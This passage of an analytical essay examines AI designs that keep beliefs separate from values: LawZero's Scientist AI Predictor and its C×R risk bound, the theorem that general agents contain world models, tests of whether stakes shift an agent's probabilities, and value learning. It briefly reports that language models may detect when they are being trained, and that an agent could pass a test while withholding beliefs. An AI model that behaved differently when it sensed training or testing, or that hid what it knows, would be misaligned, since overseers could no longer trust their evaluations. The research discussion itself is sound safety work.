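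The design depends on two training requirements, contextualization and consequence-invariance. Contextualization separates facts from reports. If many people have written that lightning never strikes twice, the training data record that they wrote it, and the Predictor estimates separately whether it is true. Consequence-invariance means that no training signal may depend on what happens because of the Predictor's answers, so developers can't choose between two versions of the Predictor by comparing events after release. They can still add later observations to the data for a new round of training, and the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks.

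Values enter after the Predictor has formed its estimate. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% probability that it would. The surrounding software then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that giving this answer would cause harm. That estimate is 30%, and the software withholds the answer after comparing this risk with the risk of saying nothing. If the risk of saying nothing were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by 42. The designers decide which harms to count and how large an increase to allow. Stakes thus determine what the system asserts, as Rudner would expect, without changing the 55% estimate, as Jeffrey would want.

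The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite this check. The limit is

C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss, before training has favoured any of them. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 1,000. They expect R to be tiny because a Predictor could cause a difficult, large-scale harm only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards the harm.

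The multiplication is sound, but its usefulness depends on two numbers that are hard to measure in a real network. Errors in a network are often related. For instance, a mistaken generalisation about one family of chemicals could lower the estimated danger in thousands of answers, even if the network has no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental patterns in C, so the argument needs evidence that C stays small.

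They also leave several problems outside the proof, including misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. They require neutral data and starting assumptions, and they specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method. This matters for Douglas's liver slides, because "This slide shows a tumour" could enter the data as a fact or as one pathologist's opinion. As a cautious default, they record most sources as reports, which should keep some hidden judgments from being treated as facts.

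LawZero has also found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That would make it harder to assume that a model tested under training conditions will behave the same way later. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so for now the case for Scientist AI rests mainly on theory.

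### What capable agents must learn about the world

Separating an AI's beliefs from its value judgments might be unnecessary if every capable agent had to learn an accurate world model anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. It shows how to recover the probabilities of events in an agent's environment from the agent's choices alone, if the agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps.

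Suppose a robot uses a door that sticks 30% of the time. A tester tells it to press a red or a blue button and then try the door 100 times. Red wins if the door sticks at most k times, and blue wins if it sticks more often. The robot should press blue when k is low and red when k is high. If it switches at about k = 30, its choices show that the door sticks about 30% of the time.

Let P be the true probability of an event and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent. Let n be the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that δ = 0.1 means it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Then

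|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives the largest possible error when δ = 0.1.

| True probability (P) | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |

Agents that can handle longer goals must contain accurate probabilities for common events. But if an event has a probability of 0.001, the possible error in the agent's estimate is still larger than the probability itself when the goal length n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn about such rare events. Many of the mistakes people most want to prevent are rare, however.

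The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see everything relevant. It also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as a fatal crash. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

A small experiment recovered probabilities from agents trained in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee didn't apply, but the probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. It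 also shows that an agent needs to succeed only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem required.

These results support part of the case against separation. An agent trained to succeed at enough different goals will learn accurate information about common events, even if its developers never reward accuracy. The goals must vary, just as a model trained on decision loss needs many thresholds before its outputs reveal exact probabilities. The theorem does not guarantee this accuracy for an agent trained for one fixed set of values.

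The result also doesn't show that the agent will report its world model honestly. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information, but make no claim about how the agent uses it or what the agent knows. Choices can reflect values as well as beliefs, but their method avoids this problem because the tester sets the goal and counts red and blue equally as success. If an agent preferred red for its own reasons, the point at which it switched would reflect both its beliefs and its values.

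### One network without a clean boundary

Another objection is that developers can't separate beliefs from values in a single network, because text prediction, human approval and rewards for completed tasks all adjust the same parameters. No part of the network therefore contains only beliefs. Even in self-driving systems with readable outputs, planning errors may have shaped the features behind those outputs.

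In some tasks, a single network can come fairly close to keeping stakes from affecting its beliefs, even without a clean internal boundary between beliefs and values. Developers can test for this by changing the stakes, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the agent's probabilities change. GPT-5 with high reasoning nearly passed such a test in Yamin and colleagues' medical study.

Developers would have to design such tests carefully. If they tell a delivery robot that a parcel is urgent, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the parcel will arrive by noon, because it will now drive there first. To avoid this effect, they should ask how likely the parcel is to arrive by noon if the robot takes a particular route. Stakes can also be evidence. A doctor who stresses the danger of missing pneumonia may have noticed something worrying about the patient, so a higher estimate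 of the chance of pneumonia could be reasonable unless the question rules this out.

An agent could pass the test and still not state everything it has learned. Scientist AI addresses this by requiring the system to express its reasoning as statements whose probabilities people can inspect. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might also contain beliefs it can't put into words.

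### Values that change through inquiry

Both designs usually treat values as a finished list of penalties, applied during training or afterwards. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) argues that people and machines may need to work out what they value before they can choose well.

They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it, and considers them equally good. On reflection, each realises that only part of the orange matters to them, the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker. "Share the orange" now covers two different outcomes, depending on who gets which part. Suppose each person values the right part at 5 and the wrong part at −5. Before they made the distinction, sharing was worth an average of 0 to each of them. Now they can choose the division worth 5 to both.

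London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain from refining its values in this way, much as it should expect to gain from free information. Their model assumes that the agent doesn't expect reflection to change its preferences in a particular direction. An agent that revised its values to justify its past actions would not meet this condition.

The orange also shows how values can properly affect which things a world model predicts. Once the arborist cares about seeds, a useful model has to predict how many the orange contains and whether they will grow. But how much the arborist wants them to grow should not change the forecast.

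A Predictor without goals can help with such inquiries but can't complete them. It can estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle. For contested moral claims, its training data record only who made them, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would discover which are true. LawZero says the training does not "produce a saint". People would still have to decide what to use the forecasts for, and might change their minds after reading them.
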